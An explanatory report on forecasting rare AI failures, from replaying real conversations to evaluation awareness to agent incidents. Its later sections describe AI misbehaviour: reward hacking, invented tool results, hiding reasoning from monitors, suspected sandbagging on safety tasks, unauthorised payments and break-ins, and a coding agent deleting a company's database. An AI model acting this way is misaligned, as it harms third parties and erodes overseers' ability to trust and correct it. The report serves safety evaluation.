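Forecasts are furthest off when the test is missing a type of input that the model will meet in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works on the model 90% of the time, while all other queries follow the line in the earlier example. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no query that uses the trick. The developer would then forecast a worst-query risk of 11% for a million queries, but about 100 of those queries would use the trick, and the true risk would be 90%.

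A better formula would not help, because the 1,000 test scores would be the same if the trick never worked. Any calculation based on them must give the same forecast whether or not the trick works, so the forecast must be wrong in at least one of those cases. Testing more queries of the same kind helps only once the test is large enough to include the trick.

The method may have done better in its original tests because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a given request from the same instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than those real users write.

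### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, measure the squared error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

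A model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous, for example if its test scores rose to match its worst failures. This happened in one experiment, run without a safeguard, where the model was supposed to keep a password secret. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a score.

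The researchers used the password game because they could not repeat the original experiments on hazardous requests without releasing potentially dangerous material. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Simply training the model to keep the secret, or correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

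In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for better performance, which reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected each forecast afterwards, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

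These errors are squared, so a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank by a factor of about 8, and a 14-fold reduction means it shrank by a factor of about 4. The password result is also less useful than it sounds, because both the new method and ordinary safety training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. When a failure is that unlikely, a developer has little reason to care whether the forecast is off by a factor of 100.

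A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test of the idea because the risk remains large enough to matter. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it produced a modest gain, reducing the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improving the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In the first attempts on these prompts, before the researchers corrected how they limited changes to the model, training ruined its ability to reply normally.

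The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots are thought to have. The language-model experiments scored only the first token of each reply, so a model could have lowered its score by revealing the password later. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none.

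The method also needs a large set of inputs that already includes the rare types, and a developer with such a set could test those types directly. Training might still be worthwhile for a company that makes many later forecasts from small tests, but it doesn't protect against types of input that nobody collected.

### Choosing the inputs most worth checking

A developer who has some idea which inputs lead to failures can test those inputs more heavily, then correct for this by weighting each result by the input's share of real use divided by its share of the test. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

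Suppose that one query in 10,000 is of a risky type, and a developer makes that type half of a 1,000-query test. Each risky query gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 200 of the 500 risky queries cause a failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is:

200 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000

At that rate, an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would have a 96% chance of finding no failures. The correction works only if the developer knows how common the risky type is in use.

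*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation. The researchers fed random strings of tokens to three very small language models and estimated how often each model would produce a particular next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Two forms of importance sampling gave better estimates than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values, and one of the extrapolation methods barely improved on a constant guess.

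The comparison did not include the line of Jones and colleagues, and a single token from a tiny model is very different from a dangerous conversation. Importance sampling also gives no useful estimate unless it finds actual failures, whereas extrapolation needs only near misses. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, which could matter for an agent with access to real systems.

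Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. For a fixed query, they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer needs estimates for many versions of a query.

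In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of it in different proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. They tested whether this could identify which requests Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, among requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. They tested only how well it sorts requests by risk, on one small model, and the trend may be less regular elsewhere.

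These last two methods could supply better values of p for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who suggested importance sampling for this purpose. Pernice and Aranguri point out that their method estimates how often a model fails in a given situation, while the tail line describes how risk varies from one query to another.

OpenAI says its LASER tool (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the data most valuable for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple model that can turn such a list into a probability. The classifier can screen a large collection of conversations with little computation, so the slower reasoning models have fewer to examine. The word "recursively" suggests that each round of results guides the next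 selection.

A tool like this is useful for finding failures, but as with a red team's attacks, the failure rate among the cases it selects is not the overall rate. If a classifier picks 1,000 conversations out of a million and 100 of them contain a failure, the rate in the whole collection is at least 0.01%, not 10%. To estimate the actual rate, a developer would have to check a random sample of the rest, or record each conversation's chance of selection and reweight the results. For failures that are less rare, OpenAI has also used 100,000 public conversations to estimate how often its models misbehave, down to rates of about 0.001%.

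## Replaying real conversations to predict a new model's failures, 2025 to 2026

Extreme-value forecasts go wrong when the test lacks a risky type of query that users send. A company that already runs a popular chatbot can reduce this problem by testing its next model on conversations people had with the current one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It suits failures common enough to appear in a few hundred thousand conversations. OpenAI has compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

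### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
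4. For each failure mode, the team writes instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and then stops changing them. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a grader flags 30 of 200,000 simulated replies, which gives a forecast of 15 per 100,000. If it later flags 140 of 700,000 real replies, the actual rate is 20 per 100,000, or 1.33 times the forecast.

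The audit does not need a test written in advance for each failure, which OpenAI lacked for sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

Three of the researchers had described OpenAI's earlier work on production evaluations in a December 2025 blog post. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of the misaligned behaviours listed in that post. OpenAI had also included experimental forecasts in the system cards (safety reports published with a model) for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

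### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

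The team tracked 20 failure modes. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime or replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader for all 20.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used "challenging prompts", taken from past conversations in which OpenAI's models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each failure would be as common as in the previous model.

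The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls these final forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

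### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%), and the challenging prompts did so 7 times (54%). Across all tracked failures that changed this much, including the misaligned behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

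Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods gave different results in five of them, and the simulation was right in all five. If neither method were better, that would happen by chance about 1 time in 32.

Three of those five cases concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they couldn't be used to predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. The simulated rates for extremism ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000, or roughly one to four replies in a sample of 200,000, so a few more or fewer could have reversed the forecast. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

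OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card says that the company built its challenging prompts around cases its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The prompts are a reasonable way to check whether a known weakness has improved. But OpenAI also used them for launch decisions, so it needed to know how well they predicted changes in real use.

### Predicting how common it will be

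Across all 60 forecasts (20 failure modes for each of three new models), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times bigger.

Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

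Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change assumption, but for GPT-5.4 it did not. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 failure modes, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows three of its best forecasts and three of its worst.

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
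|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered score was the log loss, where p is the forecast and q is the actual rate:

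Loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals q. Because the loss is averaged over all replies, common failures affect it much more than rare ones. The simulation beat the no-change assumption by 0.00097 on misstated tool results and lost to it by 0.00100 on made-up facts. The no-change assumption underestimated extremism by a factor of about five, but the simulation beat it there by only 0.000014. The failed test therefore mostly reflects a few common kinds of dishonesty and provides little information about rare, dangerous content.

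A data error at first hid part of the weakness. The researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. With the wrong number, the simulation had a slightly better average than that assumption, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found the error after seeing the results and reported the less favourable analysis.

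The team also corrected the rates predicted from the challenging prompts. After the correction, the simulation did better on six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Because the team had already seen the outcomes, it does not treat this result as confirmation. The challenging prompts were also a fairly weak baseline, because the team turned their scores into rates by fitting a separate line for each failure mode to only three older models.

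The simulation was most useful when rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 failure modes whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change that much, so they can't tell whether a large predicted change is a real warning or an artefact of the simulation.

OpenAI's summary reports the comparison with the no-change assumption only for the failures that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report on the study, describes "a prediction method that held up" and omits the failed hypothesis.

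### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn training reward in a way its developers did not intend.

Few testers would have thought to test for this failure. The automated audit found it when the researchers had GPT-5.1 continue old GPT-5 conversations, and the earlier replies in those conversations did not need to contain the failure for this to work. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release.

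This audit is limited evidence that audits find new failures, because the researchers ran it in retrospect and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1. A rarer or subtler failure would be harder to find.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly gone, when it had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of 3.2.

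An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. New failures at that rate or above are therefore unlikely, provided the audit catches every kind of failure that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is the only known case that tests this assumption.

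### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors after release, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. Let F be the original forecast from GPT-5.2 conversations, S the rate in this additional simulation, and A the actual rate:

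F / A = (F / S) × (S / A)

F / S measures the effect of using older conversations, since the model and the simulated environment are the same in both runs. S / A measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same.

Suppose F is 12, S is 8 and A is 16 per 100,000. Using older conversations raises the forecast by half, and the environment halves it. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast 25% too low. Fixing only the environment would make the forecast worse, because it would then be 50% too high.

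The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. Such errors are easier to correct than errors caused by changes in what people ask.

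A model's failure rates vary during its deployment. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain part of the variation within a deployment. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones may work better.

### Whether the model recognises a test

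Replayed conversations can also reduce the effect of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its failure rate in tests will be lower than in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
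| A separate run of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that this is a test of its alignment | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84% to 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter wrote that tool errors and other surprises also make the model suspect a test, and that this may explain why suspicion was slightly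 lower in the simulation.

Metagaming is a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines it more broadly than evaluation awareness, because a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. In one example, a model considered lying to a safety board because nobody could check its answers, then worried that a "hidden evaluation" might compare them.

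A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can grow during training. During one stage of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that some alignment training, which aims to improve a model's behaviour, at least doubled evaluation awareness.

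Measures based on a model's written reasoning may miss some metagaming, or reasoning about being graded. In a test where o3 could falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between an earlier stage of training and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing about being graded.

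Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each chat was a test or real use, and it gave similar answers for real and replayed chats. They did not report asking it to distinguish replayed chats from real ones, so The Decoder went slightly beyond the evidence when it wrote that a model in the simulation "doesn't realize it's being tested". A more capable model might notice, for example, that another model had written the earlier replies.

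Another approach is to make written tests look more like real use. One example is LURE, a set of tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers do not want. Ivanov, an outside researcher, says in a forum comment that LURE was indistinguishable from production data.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only a new reply, but replaying a coding agent's task may require hundreds of tool calls. The result of each call depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

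Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the result of each tool call. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to GPT-5.4, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

- The original conversation, so that an identical command could get the same result, including a temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
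- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Access to network services that let it read information but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

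That is a good result, but it depends on the judge. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported 42% for a newer simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The original sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and outside customers may use the agent differently from OpenAI's staff.

The GPT-5.6 simulation indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring, would be more common with the new model than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of OpenAI's internal use found an increase of similar size. This agreement is encouraging, but the simulation was not purely a forecast from the older model's use, because some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

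Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, that the model's dishonesty and disregard for users' restrictions were worrying enough to matter for everyday work.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could replace those conversations. WildChat's creators collected its transcripts in 2023 and 2024 by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

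Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes them useful for spotting large differences, but not for comparing models with similar failure rates.

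A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in replayed WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use. Because WildChat is public, an outside auditor could have found this failure without private data, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

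WildChat was much less useful for predicting failures related to agents and tools. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors for six agent-related failure modes were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. They also give an average error of a factor of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so they may be based on different kinds of average.

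Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

Anyone can use a public collection of conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. They could compare the results for 11 of the models with those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations about serious risks. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

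Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats reveal something about a model's behaviour in dangerous situations or Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Petri is the closest comparison from another laboratory, but it does not estimate how often a failure will occur in real use. Williams and colleagues have asked other companies to check how well public conversations predict failures in their own products.

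### What a replay can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so red-teaming and methods for estimating rare risks are still needed.

Past conversations also can't show how people will use a new ability. If a company gives its chatbot access to bank accounts, no earlier chat will contain a request to pay a bill. Even without a new feature, people may trust a more capable model with different tasks.

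Replays are also limited because the new model writes only one reply. A slightly more flattering model might encourage a user to confide in it, which could change the conversation over the following weeks. A replay would miss this because it starts from messages the user wrote in response to the old model. Preliminary experiments with several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But the forecast for emotional reliance, the failure mode closest to the allegations in Raine, was too low by a factor of three for GPT-5.4. The published results do not show whether the missing turns or the simulated environment caused that error.

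Comparing forecasts with real use doesn't reveal every problem with the graders. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. False alarms also matter when failures are rare, because even a few can outnumber the real failures. If a grader checks 100,000 replies, flags all 5 that contain a failure and also flags 10 harmless ones, two thirds of its flags are wrong.

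### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method for real releases. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that the model would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk and released the model. It counted a change as significant if the probability of one that large arising by chance was at most 10%, and it did not adjust for testing many failure modes, so one or both of these changes may be noise.

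The simulation had become more accurate. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's known failure rates, its estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulated environment but not the effect of new kinds of conversation.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It said it would prioritize such checks in future. Until a company compares each forecast with the outcome, users and regulators have to trust that the forecasts are accurate.

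The graders may also become less reliable as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grader reads the model's reasoning, and Astra was less likely to write incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to.

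Flags could fall by the same amount whether a model misbehaves half as often or reveals half as much of its misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, calls apparent improvement together with better concealment "exactly the scary combination". Transformer reported that Williams, the simulation study's first author, told people he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

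OpenAI's other tests suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are from before OpenAI gave the models its usual rules on when to ask for confirmation. The tests used deliberately difficult situations, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

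## Agents that act on their own: limited release, monitoring and tests built from incidents, 2026

A person can notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent acts without that check. If it deletes a file or makes a payment, the damage may be permanent. A long task also gives it more chances to go wrong. The harm can reach people who never used the product, such as the owners of a website the agent visits.

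### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and all the backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

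Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had standing instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked. But the company's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he pointed out that Railway let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access was far too broad.

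Crane had chosen both vendors, so he had a reason to blame them. Still, PocketOS and Railway could have limited the damage without predicting the model's mistake. The kind of failure analysis car makers use would have shown that one command could destroy everything. Storing backups elsewhere would have prevented that, whether an agent or an employee gave the command.

The loss may not have been permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source than the others, says Railway's chief executive later helped restore data.

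### Succeeding every time

Companies give agents the same kind of task repeatedly, so an average success rate can mislead them. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight straight successes, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of attempts.

Researchers write the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts as pass^k, and the chance of succeeding at least once as pass@k. For this agent, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. A mathematician who can check each attempted proof needs only one good attempt, so pass@k is the better guide. Pass^k is more useful to an airline that lets an agent issue refunds, because every refund has to be right.

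The 43% figure also holds only if the agent is equally likely to fail at every task. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors. They divide reliability into four dimensions.

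| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most agents coped with faulty tools, but rewording still tripped many |
| Predictability | Asked each agent afterwards how confident it was | Newer models' confidence matched their average accuracy better, but did not always separate right answers from wrong ones |
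| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds at four tasks out of five and always fails at the fifth is 80% accurate and scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task is also 80% accurate but scores only 0.6², or 0.36.

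An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that scored a task zero unless all five attempts had the same result. The corrected formula gives partial credit, but with only five attempts it tends to make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance.

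Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it. The least accurate agent, for example, has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so accuracy and reliability are more closely linked than the conclusion suggests.

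Individual models provide more convincing evidence. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Even the best score for consistent outcomes was 0.87, which an agent would get if, on one task in five, one of its five results differed from the rest.

The researchers keep safety out of the overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. Their safety score can still hide them, because it is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25 and serious ones 1, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its database needs to know the number of serious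 violations.

How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but is unacceptable if it works alone.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's 19 cases

Unlike PocketOS, Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had not chosen to use an agent. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026 when it broke into one of the agency's statistics portals and retrieved public and non-public data.

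OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

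In September, OpenAI released six reports of such cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total was 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model being tested paid for something with cryptocurrency that its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included the question of permission, but it made the payment anyway. OpenAI found the incident in September.

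In another case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. Such mistakes can teach a model to cheat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explains that a scoring program still gives the reward when it does not detect the cheating.

Suppose a task is impossible, so an honest attempt scores 0, and the grader misses one instance of cheating in five. If undetected cheating scores 1 and detected cheating scores 0, cheating scores 0.2 on average, and training will favour it. A better grader reduces the incentive to cheat but removes it only if the grader catches every instance. If the agent instead scored 0.5 for stopping and reporting that the task was impossible, stopping would score higher than cheating. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that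 reward this.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of a restricted test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic both put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

### Pausing, testing and restoring access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what the company did after a model failed in ways its evaluations had missed. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had given access to a limited group of staff. To finish a task, the model sometimes went beyond the limits people had set.

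OpenAI's response had four stages:

1. It paused access to the model.
2. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
3. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user.
4. It restored limited access and continued monitoring.

The monitor follows whole tasks because actions that are each acceptable can have an unacceptable result when combined. In a hypothetical example, an agent asked to save storage space moves old customer records to an archive and later shortens how long the archive keeps files. A person might approve either action, but the two together delete the records.

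Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low severity. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed. The company gave no figures for either result.

On 21 July, the day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that during internal tests of hacking ability, other agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but its monitors did not run on those tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One team had noticed early signs in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how significant those signs were. Hugging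 Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert.

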